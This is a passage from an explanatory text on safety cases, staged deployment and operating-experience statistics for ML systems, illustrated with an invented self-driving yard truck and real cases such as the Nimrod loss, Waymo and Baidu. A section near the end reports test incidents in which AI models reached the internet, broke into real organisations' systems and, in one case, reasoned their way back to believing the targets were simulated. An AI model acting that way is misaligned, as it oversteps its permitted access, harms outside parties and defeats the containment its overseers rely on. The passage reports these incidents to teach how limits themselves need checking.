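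| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and valid | Staged pictures may not resemble real work | Pictures from the site |
| 4 | Whether anyone understands what matters | The list may omit the condition that causes misses | A simpler site; long observation; knowledge from outside the team |

More testing of the same kind helps mainly at level 2. A team could take a million pictures and still know no more about a condition it never thought to photograph. Researchers have tried to combine all the doubts in a safety case into a single confidence figure, but Burton and Herd note that the inputs are uncertain and partly subjective.

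Burton and Herd conclude that a convincing argument may be possible where the environment and task are uncertain but engineers understand the system well, or where the task is well defined but the model is opaque. They consider a convincing argument inconceivable with current methods where the environment, the task and the system are all highly uncertain. The truck's model is opaque, so its safety case depends on keeping the site and the task simple. For a pedestrian detector, Burton and Herd suggest relaxing the requirement so that the system detects every obstacle, human or not, which removes the need to define a person.

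### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false, and engineers usually write it as a clause beginning with "unless". *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small drone: the battery charge is enough to complete the flight, *unless* the battery monitor is uncalibrated. The team must then rule out the defeater, reduce it or admit that it remains.

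Gohar and colleagues sorted the defeaters they found into seven categories:

- logical fallacies, such as concluding that a drone is sound because its battery is new
- problems of context, including faults, human error and weather
- invalid evidence, such as training data that left out local wind patterns
- missing, wrong or outdated requirements
- structural weaknesses, such as having no backup
- deliberate attack
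- uncertainty, including things that nobody has foreseen

The taxonomy rests on only six safety arguments from ten papers, some of them Gohar and colleagues' own work on drones. The categories overlap, and the team has not yet tested them with users. One entry is doubtful because it classifies inferring that a drone is safe from 100 flights without trouble as the gambler's fallacy. The inference is weak, but the flights are still some evidence of safety, and the gambler's fallacy is a different mistake. The taxonomy is still useful as a checklist, because people who wrote an argument tend to look for doubts they can already answer. Gohar and colleagues warn that a fixed list can also discourage reviewers from thinking of anything new.

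### Attacking and repairing the record

An assessor would probably start with the 99.9%, which is an average over all 36 combinations. The single miss was a crouching, partly hidden worker in rain. One miss in the 30 pictures of that combination is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate of up to 15%. Even for the combinations without a miss, a perfect score on 30 pictures can't rule out that the model misses nearly one person in ten, as with the 29 weld defects in ONR's project.

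The pictures may not be separate trials either. If the team took all 30 while one colleague walked past the truck, it has tested the model on only one encounter. The assessor would also ask what the test subjects were wearing. If they all wore high-visibility vests, the results don't show how the model would perform with a visiting delivery driver in a dark coat.

The team could answer these objections by counting encounters instead of pictures, using different people on different days, half of them without vests. With 300 encounters per combination and no more than two misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate falls to about 2%. At 50 staged encounters an hour, 30 combinations take 180 hours, and the team also has to wait for rain. In this example it never gets enough data for the six combinations with both rain and low sun, so it removes them from the operating domain and parks the truck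 in those conditions. The assessor might add that with 30 separate limits, one or two could be wrong by chance.

The draft doesn't mention a separate assurance team. As in AMLAS, such a team should run the tests on data that the developers have never seen.

The next defeater is that the alternative may not serve the whole purpose of the original practice. A count of conditions can't reveal behaviour triggered by a condition that isn't on the list. The team can improve the list by showing it to drivers and yard workers, who know where people kneel and what they carry, but cannot establish that it is complete. The team should therefore claim only that the alternative serves part of the purpose, and list the rest under remaining uncertainty.

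This makes the compensating measures more important, and the draft's only measure is the driver, who may have stopped watching the road because the brake is automatic. A conventional speed limiter works whether or not the driver is paying attention. At 8 km/h, a driver who notices someone eight metres ahead has 3.6 seconds before the vehicle reaches them, compared with 1.9 seconds at 15 km/h.

The first two entries of the record survive. The others change:

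| Entry | Repaired version |
| --- | --- |
| Alternative | Separate encounters in 30 combinations, half with people not wearing vests; the truck stays parked when rain and low sun coincide. Drivers and yard workers reviewed the list |
| Evidence | The assurance team staged 300 encounters per combination, 9,000 in all, with no more than two misses in any combination |
| Remaining uncertainty | Conditions that nobody listed; whether staged behaviour resembles real work. The safety case claims no failure rate for the model |
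| Compensating measures | A conventional limiter holds the truck to 8 km/h wherever people share the roadway; a separate footpath on the busiest stretch |
| Approver | The company's technical safety authority, with written comments from an outside ML specialist |
| Reopened by | A new model or camera; a change to the speed limit, footpath or work clothes; any occasion when the driver brakes for a person before the system does; otherwise six months |

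The driver's pedal appears in the last entry because the truck can't log its own misses. The repaired record claims less than the draft, and most of the protection now comes from the limiter and the footpath. An assessor could still reject it if they judged the remaining risk at 8 km/h too high, but the disagreement would be about that risk rather than an average of 99.9%.

### The case against safety cases

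The most serious criticism of documents like this is that their writers already know the answer they want. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, has long argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that agrees with them. The best-known example is Nimrod XV230, a British reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 when leaking fuel ignited on a hot pipe. All 14 people on board were killed.

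*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job". The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the passages quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, and it missed the key dangers. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The inquiry concluded, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

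Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the Nimrod safety case had not properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including the fatal one. Hardly anyone at the aircraft's home base knew that the safety case existed. He also listed a dozen faults in military safety cases generally. They were too long, consultants wrote them without knowing the aircraft, and auditors examined the process instead of the substance. Their writers also set out to show that a system was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe, which made the safety cases self-fulfilling.

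A good past record makes this mistake easier to make. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports the inquiry's observation that, judged only by past incidents, the Challenger space shuttle and the Piper Alpha oil platform could both have seemed safe the day before they were destroyed.

Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, which he calls invaluable when people use them properly. He proposed renaming them "risk cases", making them short, and having the people who operate and maintain the equipment help write them. Like the York researchers John McDermid and Tim Kelly, he thought a safety case should argue that the risks are controlled, and show where they are not, instead of arguing that the system is safe. He welcomed the Ministry of Defence's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, in a statement titled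 *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009).

Defeaters are another reply, since a team that uses them has to write down how it could be wrong. Neither reply fully answers Leveson. A team can choose to list only the defeaters it knows how to dismiss, and renaming a document doesn't change what its writers want. But removing safety cases wouldn't remove the bias. A team that assumes its truck is safe can fill in a prescriptive checklist just as carelessly, and would leave less written reasoning to challenge.

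The usual remedy is independent review, and the evidence for it is mixed. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, and still failed. Haddon-Cave found similar weaknesses in evidence to the Ladbroke Grove rail crash inquiry, where a former railway inspector said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. When Imrie and colleagues tried out AMLAS-RL on a simulated delivery vehicle, tests from difficult starting positions revealed failures that the developers' own tests had missed. That is one small simulation, but together with the two inquiries it suggests that a reviewer's independence matters less than what the reviewer does. An assessor who visits the site, collects new data and can refuse approval is likely to find more than one who only reads the team's documents.

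### How small deviations add up

Haddon-Cave traces the loss of the Nimrod to several decisions and events rather than one. Designers had put fuel near hot pipes decades earlier. Leaks in the 1970s and 1980s came to seem ordinary, which he calls the "normalization of deviance". Later the aircraft flew more often, grew older and stayed in service past its planned retirement, while the ministry cut budgets and reorganised. People accepted each change against a background that already included the earlier ones.

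Deviations can combine in the same way. MISRA warns that the protection one guideline gives may depend on another, so a deviation from the second can remove that protection without anyone noticing. Its example record shows how easily one deviation can lead to another. The engineers carry out the approved change with a macro, which the compiler expands into code, and in the last sentence they accept that this breaks another guideline.

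Suppose three further decisions follow the truck's repaired record, again with invented figures. Maintenance staff clean the camera lens weekly instead of daily, which raises the miss rate by half. Builders close the footpath for three months, so that three times as many people step into the truck's path. The transport manager raises the limiter from 8 to 10 km/h to keep up with deliveries, which increases the energy of a collision by 56%. Each decision has a sensible explanation and its own signature. Together they multiply the number of misses per hour by

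1.5 × 3 = 4.5,

and each resulting collision would be more severe. Two of the three changes should reopen the record for the camera model, but the people who approved them may never have seen it.

The risk from deviations accumulates even when they are unrelated. If a team approves 20, and each has a 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all are sound is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

A shared register helps if it lists the assumptions and compensating measures that each deviation relies on. Anyone asked to approve a change to the footpath can then search for other records that depend on it. The approver should also compare the whole set of deviations with the original safety case, because every step looks small when compared with last month's situation. At the end of a project, MISRA requires a similar summary that lists every guideline and the level of compliance achieved. Where different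 parts of the software followed different rules, the summary reports the worst case.

Banning deviations would not work for ML. Embedded Computing Design's *Understand the new MISRA compliance and deviations guidance* describes company policies that range from allowing no deviations to using them freely just to document non-compliance. Under a total ban, the truck's team would have to report nearly complete code coverage for its neural network, which would be accurate but worthless. MISRA suggests that customer and supplier agree at the start to treat many of its required guidelines as mandatory, because experience shows that only a few ever give a compelling reason to deviate. An ML team could do the same with independent test data and version control, and deviate only from practices that don't work on a trained model.

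## Deploying in a limited capacity

The invented truck's repaired record still leaves doubts about conditions that nobody listed and about how people behave on an ordinary working day. More staged tests can't settle these doubts, so the team has to run the system on the real site before they can fully justify relying on it. Limited deployment makes this tolerable by restricting the system's authority, operating domain, scale or duration while the team gathers evidence. ONR also sees phased use as a way to learn which extra controls a system can do without.

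### Ways to limit a deployment

| Limit | Risk it removes | Evidence it yields | Evidence it cannot yield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shadow mode | Harm from the system's outputs | Accuracy on live inputs; how often the system would act | How people and the surroundings react to its actions |
| Advice to a human | Wrong actions that the person recognises | Whether people understand and use the advice | How the system performs without the person |
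| Action after human approval | Wrong actions that the person rejects in time | How often people refuse, and why | Whether they really checked what they approved |
| Narrow operating domain | Hazards of the excluded conditions | Performance inside the domain | Performance outside it |
| Low speed or force | Severe injuries; some collisions | How people behave around a working system | Whether it acts early enough at full speed |
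| Few units | Harm to many people at once | Close observation of each unit | Faults that stop a whole fleet |
| Short duration | Total exposure | Faults that appear early | Seasonal changes, wear and slowly formed habits |

Teams usually combine several limits, such as running a single truck at low speed. The low speed makes any injuries less severe, and using only one truck exposes fewer people to the risk.

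Low speed has a catch that is easy to calculate. Suppose the invented truck takes half a second to react to a detection and then slows by 2.5 metres per second every second. At speed *v* it needs

d = 0.5v + v² / (2 × 2.5)

metres to stop, which is 2.1 metres at 8 km/h and 5.6 metres at 15 km/h. A model that first notices crouching workers at four metres would stop in time on every occasion in a slow trial, and would hit them at full speed. The team therefore needs to record the distance at which the model detects each person, as well as whether the truck stopped.

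### What shadow mode can and cannot show

In shadow mode, a system runs on live inputs but its outputs have no effect. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a trial in Britain's National Health Service in which the AI read real chest X-rays but radiologists couldn't see its output. Because the trial didn't change anyone's care, hospital governance teams could approve it as a service evaluation. The project team used the results to help choose the AI's settings and prepare its safety case.

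Hiding the output also keeps it from influencing the outcomes used to evaluate the model. At Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, a model predicted how long each new heart patient would stay. According to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, the trial covered 1,052 admissions over six months in 2024, and clinicians never saw the predictions. A doctor who had seen a prediction of three days might have planned the discharge for the third day, making the prediction come true.

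The hospital eventually learns how long every patient stayed, so it can score each prediction. The truck can't log the people its model misses, but its team could mount a laser scanner that only logs solid objects in the truck's path, and have a reviewer watch the footage whenever the scanner detected something and the model detected nobody. Without a second source like this, the team could run shadow mode for a month and record many detections but still be unable to calculate a miss rate.

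Even with good records, shadow mode never shows how people would respond to the model's actions. If the model would have braked for a shadow, the team can count a false stop, but it can't learn whether the driver would have hit his head or started to distrust the brake. The later frames also come from a truck that kept moving, so they differ from what the model would have received after stopping.

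People's responses to a system can change its performance considerably. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* evaluates a model that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It measures performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a random patient who develops the condition above a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5. Many hospitals let staff mute the alerts for a while, and when the researchers modelled this, the AUC fell to 0.53 because muting early false alarms also silenced later alerts that mattered. The study covered one regional health system and a version of the model not tuned to local data, so other hospitals may do better. An ordinary silent trial would not have shown the problem, because staff in one receive no alerts to mute.

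### A silent trial followed by live use

*From prediction to practice* (McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues, 2026) reports both stages for a model at the University Hospital of Zurich that predicts which outpatients will miss an MRI appointment. The stakes are lower than for a truck's brake, but the design is unusually clear.

The team trained the model on 38,141 appointments from 2015 to 2021, of which patients missed 16.6%. Its AUC was 0.65 on data held back from training. The team then ran it silently for 13 months on 5,882 new appointments, and the AUC fell to 0.61. McMahon and colleagues attribute part of the fall to drift. In the early training years, staff had entered no reason for about 13–15% of appointments, and a missing reason was among the model's strongest predictors of a missed appointment. By the silent run, better record-keeping had reduced that share to 5–6%, though patients'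 behaviour may not have changed.

The silent trial also let the team rehearse extracting the data, making predictions and passing them to staff. The system then ran live for nine months in 2023. On calling days, the team randomly split high-risk patients between a group that got a reminder call and a control group that didn't. High-risk patients on other days joined the control group.

| Group | Appointments | Missed |
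| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 460 | 22.0% |
| Called | 274 | 21.9% |
| – answered | 158 | 18.4% |
| – did not answer | 116 | 26.7% |

The calls made no measurable difference overall. The last two rows don't show that the calls worked for people who picked up, because patients who answer the phone may be more likely to keep appointments anyway, as McMahon and colleagues acknowledge. The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the called and control groups runs to roughly six percentage points either way.

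The silent stage correctly showed that the model could still pick out patients at higher risk. Only the live stage could show that acting on the predictions was useless, or nearly so, and only because it had a control group. The team would have struggled to interpret a comparison of 2023 with earlier years, since the hospital's rate of missed appointments had ranged from 12% to 22% during the training period.

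### Advice, approval and complacency

A system that advises can be wrong without causing harm, as long as somebody notices the mistake. *From compute to care* describes CHARTwatch, which checks the records of a Canadian hospital's general medical patients every hour and sends "high risk" alerts to the phones of doctors and senior nurses, who decide what to do. A stricter arrangement is action after approval, in which the system prepares an action and waits for a person to approve it. Waiting for approval would take too long for the truck's automatic brake.

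The usual objection to both arrangements is that people who supervise a reliable machine stop paying attention. This is called automation complacency, and it gets worse as the machine improves. With one encounter an hour and a 99.9% detection rate, the truck's driver sees about two misses in roughly two thousand encounters a year. He comes to expect the truck to stop and gets almost no practice at catching its misses.

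The best-known death in a self-driving trial occurred in March 2018, when an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the driver's inattention, but also criticised Uber for poor oversight of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency.

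High agreement between people and a machine doesn't show whether the people are checking its output. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* notes that such agreement may reflect either appropriate reliance or over-reliance. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a possible example. The system reads clinical notes and identifies side effects of cancer treatment. After a three-month silent run on 884 notes, 17 research staff reviewed notes with and without its suggestions. The suggestions cut the median time per note from 428 to 242 seconds. Agreement among the staff on the severity of side effects rose from 0.22–0.51 to 0.82–0.85, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

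Accuracy improved less. More of the staff's answers matched the reference answers completely, but their overall accuracy on severity did not clearly change. The suggestions may have helped staff resolve ambiguous notes in the same sensible way, but staff may also have accepted the same suggestions, including the wrong ones. A team running an approval stage should try to separate these explanations, which Gallifant and colleagues did not set out to do.

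A team can measure supervision directly. The truck's team could place a dummy on a closed stretch of road, switch off the automatic brake without telling the driver, and time his reaction. A hospital could have reviewers record their own answer before they see the machine's. These checks take time, and people may behave better once they suspect a test. Still, a safety case that relies on an attentive driver needs some evidence that he is attentive. If the checks go badly, telling him to concentrate is unlikely to help for long. The team should stop claiming that supervision reduces the risk, and reduce the truck's speed or exposure.

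### Running the stages

A staged deployment loosens a system's limits in stages, and the team should write the entry and exit criteria for each stage before it begins. Entry criteria state what must be in place, such as working logs, trained staff and a tested fallback. Exit criteria state what results would justify moving to the next stage. If the team sets exit criteria after seeing the results, it will be tempted to accept whatever it observed. The Zurich team, for example, calculated in advance that it needed 200 appointments to have an 80% chance of detecting one fewer missed appointment a week.

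Medical guidance increasingly describes this sequence. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* puts the silent run first and allows a pilot only once the system has met its success criteria. The pilot then runs with explicit human approval, limited privileges and a tested fallback. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* proposes switching on alerts one bed or one hospital unit at a time, with stop rules.

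During each stage, somebody has to monitor more than the error rate. For the truck, useful signals include how often the driver overrides the brake, how often the camera gets dirty, and how close people come before the truck reacts. The team can't rely only on serious failures, such as collisions, to reveal problems, because they are rare and are what the team is trying to prevent.

A stop condition is a signal that requires the team to suspend the system without first debating the cause. According to *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a clinical system should stop when required inputs are missing or its performance leaves predefined limits. Rollback, which means returning to an earlier version or stage, is straightforward only while the old arrangement still exists. For example, a site that has removed its footpath because the trucks now brake for people can't roll back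 quickly.

The decision to expand a deployment should belong to someone who doesn't gain from expanding it, but many people should be able to stop it. A driver who thinks an automated brake is behaving oddly should be able to switch it off without a meeting first. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, warn that unclear responsibility leads to poor oversight and missed hazards. Of the 22 demonstration projects they reviewed, only one, on AI for an ambulance service, had applied a method for understanding the wider work around the technology. Without such a method, a team may not know who has to deal with a warning.

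Existing frameworks give the least guidance on what to do once a system is running. A review cited in *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* found that 84% of frameworks for introducing healthcare AI covered planning, but only 24% covered improvement after deployment. Thresholds for action and the frequency of reviews remain poorly specified, so most teams will have to choose and justify their own.

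### Four stages for the invented truck

The site and all the figures are invented. The site has six trucks. The 8 km/h limiter and the ban on driving in rain with low sun stay in force at every stage.

| Stage | Limits | Enter when | Advance when | Stop or step back when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Shadow mode | Two trucks, eight weeks; model disconnected from the brake | The model has passed the staged encounters; camera and scanner logs work | Reviewers have explained every miss; at most one false stop per 20 hours | Any command from the model reaches the brake |
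| 2. Warning | Two trucks, eight weeks; a buzzer alerts the driver, who brakes | Drivers have trained with the buzzer | In surprise checks with the buzzer off, drivers brake as promptly as before | Drivers brake later, or start disabling the buzzer |
| 3. Automatic braking | One truck, one route, dry daylight, twelve weeks | Brake, controller and limiter have passed conventional tests; yard workers know about the trial | No stop condition is open; false stops have hurt nobody; surprise checks still show attentive drivers | A driver has to brake for a person first; a sudden stop hurts someone; the limiter fails |
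| 4. Whole site | Two more trucks at a time, up to six; the full operating domain; six months | The outside ML specialist has reviewed stage 3 | Permission lapses unless the safety authority renews it | As in stage 3, or the same fault appears on two trucks |

The company's technical safety authority approves each move. The transport manager, who has deliveries to make, can stop the trial but can't expand it. Any driver or yard worker can also stop it.

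Stage 2 can be riskier than shadow mode, even though the truck still never brakes by itself. A driver who hears the buzzer for every person in the first week may start to wait for it, and a miss is then more dangerous than it was when he had no buzzer. The exit criterion therefore concerns the drivers, not the model.

Stage 4 adds rain and dusk, which stage 3 excluded. The team needs separate results for each, so it should introduce them one at a time on some of the trucks and keep the rest under stage 3 conditions. If it adds four trucks, rain and a new route in the same week, it will have trouble explaining an increase in missed detections.

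The durations let the team see a range of shifts and weather, but they are much too short to demonstrate a low rate of dangerous failures, which takes far more hours of driving. The plan also allows for stopping before stage 4. If drivers in stage 2 brake later than they used to, the company might abandon the camera and keep the limiter and the footpath.

### A driverless taxi service that grew by stages

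As it expands, Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, restricts who may ride and where. In San Diego it began in early 2026 with a safety driver behind the wheel. In July it announced rides without a driver, first for employees and then for the public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo is starting robotaxi service in San Diego* (2026). In September it began gradually admitting people from a waiting list there and in Denver and Tampa, as Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. By 14 October anybody in San Diego could hail a car, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

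Waymo took longer in San Antonio, where it invited its first riders in February and opened the service to everyone in October. It chose the first riders from tens of thousands who had downloaded its app and said it would add more on a rolling basis to ensure "a seamless experience", according to SVDaily's *Waymo Launches in Four New Cities* (2026). As that phrase suggests, a company also has commercial reasons to grow slowly, so a staged rollout doesn't prove that safety evidence controls the pace.

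Hindustan Times' *Waymo to roll out driverless vehicles in 4 new US cities* (2026) reports that Waymo had about 4,000 cars and had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver. Waymo says its technology has cut crashes by up to 94% compared with human drivers in the cities where it already operates. Its cars had also driven into flooded roads, and some got stuck in traffic on the Fourth of July until their batteries ran out.

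In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Dnistran reports in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban* that several had entered active construction zones and that the department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban followed a June recall of nearly 3,800 vehicles, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026). Waymo went further than the order required and paused freeway rides throughout the United States, but it kept serving city streets.

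One objection to limited deployment is that results from easy conditions do not transfer to harder ones. For example, a total of 220 million miles combines driving in quiet suburbs with driving everywhere else, so it is weak evidence of how a car will handle a freeway lane that a road crew closed an hour ago. A team can respond by limiting each claim to the conditions that produced the evidence. It can also choose a trial area with some of the difficult conditions the system will eventually face, while keeping speeds and the number of vehicles low enough that mistakes are tolerable. Waymo partly does this in Denver, where it wants experience of snow.

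The freeway ban also shows the value of an operating domain with clear internal boundaries, because the regulator could withdraw one part of the service and leave the rest running. But the regulator stepped in after repeated incidents. The company's own stop condition, if tied to construction zones, might have been triggered sooner.

### A service that regulators halted

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis belonging to the Chinese company Baidu stopped on the streets of Wuhan. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reports that some passengers were stranded in fast-moving traffic. Local police thought a system fault was the likely cause. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that the authorities suspended Baidu's service in Wuhan and stopped issuing new permits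 nationally, so companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new tests or enter new cities.

Stopping is the standard fallback for a vehicle that can't continue safely. One stopped car is usually only a nuisance, but a hundred stopped at once are a hazard because they block other traffic and probably emergency vehicles. A trial with five cars would have given little warning of this. The team behind the invented truck has the same problem on a smaller scale. If a shared software update makes all six trucks stop together, they could block the only route to the loading bay, so the team should install updates on one truck before the others.

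Weak stop conditions can harm companies other than the one whose system fails. After Baidu's outage, China's national freeze also held back companies whose cars had kept running. Semafor reports that Waymo had a similar but less dramatic outage in San Francisco in December, so Baidu's rivals had little reason to assume the problem was unique to Baidu.

### A restricted release of a general-purpose model

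The operating domain of a general-purpose AI model is hard to define because people can use it for almost anything, so developers limit deployment mainly by restricting who gets access. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as its most capable model for cybersecurity tasks. The company kept access tightly limited because attackers could misuse those abilities.

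Limiting access to selected users removes the risk from most would-be attackers and provides evidence about how those users work with the model. The developer can't learn from this evidence what hostile strangers would try, but can pay experts to imitate them.

Limiting a release also depends on the security of everyone who has access. VPNCentral's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment* relays a Bloomberg report that a small group got in through another company's systems on the day of the announcement. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating. The account is second-hand and doesn't establish what the group did, but it identifies the right weak point, since each partner that joins a restricted release adds more passwords and staff through which outsiders could get in.

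### The limits need assurance too

The safety of a limited deployment depends on its limits, which can fail without anybody noticing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) gives an example. Anthropic was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. The tests used fictional targets, and the instructions said that the models had no internet access. In fact they had access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that ran the test environment. In three incidents, models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

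The earliest incident dated from April, and Anthropic found it in late July, when a similar disclosure by OpenAI prompted a review of 141,006 test runs. Six of those runs were involved in the incidents. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed anything. Occasional spot checks would probably have missed the problem too, because a reviewer who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

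Anthropic had run the models without the safeguards it adds to public versions because it wanted to measure what they could do. It acknowledges that this is safe only if the containment works. A limit that doesn't work can therefore be worse than none if people trust it, because they remove other protections.

The models also responded differently once there were signs that the targets were real. One carried on, another reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic cautions against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents. In any case, a limit shouldn't rely on the system under test to recognise it, and telling a model "you have no internet access" doesn't block its access.

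Anthropic's remedies include checking every route to the internet before a test and monitoring the logs during the test. The truck's team can apply the same approach. In stage 1 it should unplug the cable between the model and the brake instead of changing a software setting, then send a braking command and confirm that nothing happens. Before stage 3 it should request 15 km/h from the controller near the loading bay and check that the limiter blocks the request. It should repeat both checks after maintenance, because a mechanic who finds an unplugged cable may plug it back in.

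### When a pilot becomes permanent

Pilot deployments often continue after they have served their purpose, because the equipment is paid for, the staff are used to it, and nobody has a particular reason to ask whether the pilot should go on. The site might run stage 3 for two years, still relying on a temporary laser scanner and keeping a log that nobody reads any more.

An expiry date makes ending the deployment the default. If permission for stage 4 expires after six months, the automatic brakes are switched off unless the safety authority signs a renewal and gives its reasons. The Zurich trial had a fixed end of this kind, and its results could be judged against a question the team had set beforehand.

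Expiry dates have weaknesses. A manager can renew a permission without thinking about it, and switching a system off may be dangerous if people have come to depend on it. The truck's drivers might need a week of retraining before they work without the automatic brake. The team can reduce this risk by having them drive without it for one shift a month, which also keeps the fallback in working order.

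### Who bears the risk of learning

A passenger who hails a driverless car has chosen to take part in its development. The developer gains the experience and most of the profit, but some of the risk falls on people such as nearby cyclists, who never agreed to it and may never use the service.

Medical research has ethics committees to review trials. The Zurich team asked one whether its work needed approval and received a waiver for collecting and processing the data. For American research, *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes ethics review even for a silent trial, including checks for unfair performance across patient groups. Developers must also document how the system performs on difficult images before it influences care. A road trial usually needs a permit from a transport authority, but nobody asks pedestrians for their consent.

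Developers can reply that the existing risk isn't zero either. Human drivers kill people every day, so if a driverless service would prevent most crashes, delaying it also harms people. This is a serious argument for running trials but a much weaker one for running them loosely, because at the start of a trial the developer doesn't yet know that the system is safer, and the figures suggesting that it is often come from the developer.

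Individual consent is impractical on a public road, so bystanders need other protections. The limits should keep the likely harm to a bystander low even if the system performs badly. Someone outside the company should be able to stop the trial, as California's regulator did. The developer should publish what went wrong, since the public bore the consequences. By late April, nearly a month after the Wuhan outage, Baidu had not commented on its cause.

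Workers on the invented site fall between the passenger and the cyclist, because they know about the truck but can't avoid the yard without losing their jobs. British employers have to consult workers about the safety effects of new technology. Consultation would also improve the trial, because workers can tell the team when they kneel behind pallets. Telling them which truck is under test may make them keep away from it, which would spoil some of the evidence. The team should tell them anyway and allow for the effect when it interprets the results.

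## How much confidence operating experience can give

Suppose the hypothetical truck finishes stage 3, its twelve weeks of automatic braking on one route, without missing anybody. The team wants to calculate how much confidence this record gives. The calculation is short, but its assumptions are hard to satisfy for a system that contains ML.

### Failure-free demands

A demand is an occasion on which the safety function has to act, here a person in the truck's path. Let *p* be the probability that the function fails on a demand. If demands are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below *p*, the team needs enough demands to bring this chance down to 5%:

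(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.01 the answer is 299. A team that allows for one failure needs the chance of *at most one* to fall to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05,

which takes 473 demands. At one encounter per hour of driving, two or three trucks on eight-hour shifts meet about 20 people a day between them, which gives these durations:

| Claim | Failures seen | Demands needed | Working days at 20 demands a day |
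| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p below 0.01 | 0 | 299 | 15 |
| p below 0.01 | 1 | 473 | 24 |
| p below 0.001 | 0 | 2,995 | 150 |
| p below 0.0001 | 0 | 29,956 | 1,498, or about six years |

The team has to choose the permitted number of failures before it starts. If it plans for 299 clean demands but extends the test to 473 demands after seeing one failure, a system with a failure probability of exactly 0.01 has a 7.6% chance of passing, because it gets two chances to pass. The test can also reject a good system. A system that fails on only one demand in 1,000, ten times better than the claim requires, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 demands.

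Here, "95% confidence" means that if the failure rate were above the limit, a failure-free record this long would occur at most 5% of the time (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). It doesn't mean that the system has a 95% probability of meeting its target. To calculate that probability, the team also has to state what it believed about the failure rate before the test.

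### Failure-free hours

For a function in constant or frequent use, engineers count hours. If dangerous failures arrive at a steady rate λ, the chance of none in *t* hours is e^(−λt), and the same reasoning gives

t ≥ −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ.

For a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the upper limit for SIL 1, this comes to about 300,000 failure-free hours. One truck driving 2,000 hours a year would need 150 years, and the site's six trucks together would need 25. SIL 2 would take ten times as long.

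Stage 3 provides about 480 hours of operation. If the system missed nothing in that time, the team could claim a miss rate of at most about one in 160 hours. That limit is far weaker than SIL 1 and weaker than the miss rate the team had already measured in its tests.

### Four assumptions

The demands have to be independent. If one worker crosses ten times in an hour wearing the same clothes, the model has faced closer to one demand than ten. If all 299 demands came from just 30 people, the 95% limit would rise from 1% to nearly 10%. Salako and Zhao (2022) account for correlation in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* by adding a second unknown, the probability that a system fails again straight after a failure. For the truck, whose misses tend to repeat, this probability could be much higher than the ordinary miss rate.

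The system also has to stay the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts testing as support for a reliability claim only if the software version is the same. If the truck's developers retrain the model after 250 demands without a failure, the count, strictly speaking, goes back to zero. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assessor might treat the overall failure rate as constant even while the ML changes, if a simple safety subsystem without ML keeps that rate far below the ML component's own. The truck's team could argue this if the truck had a laser scanner, but not for the camera model alone.

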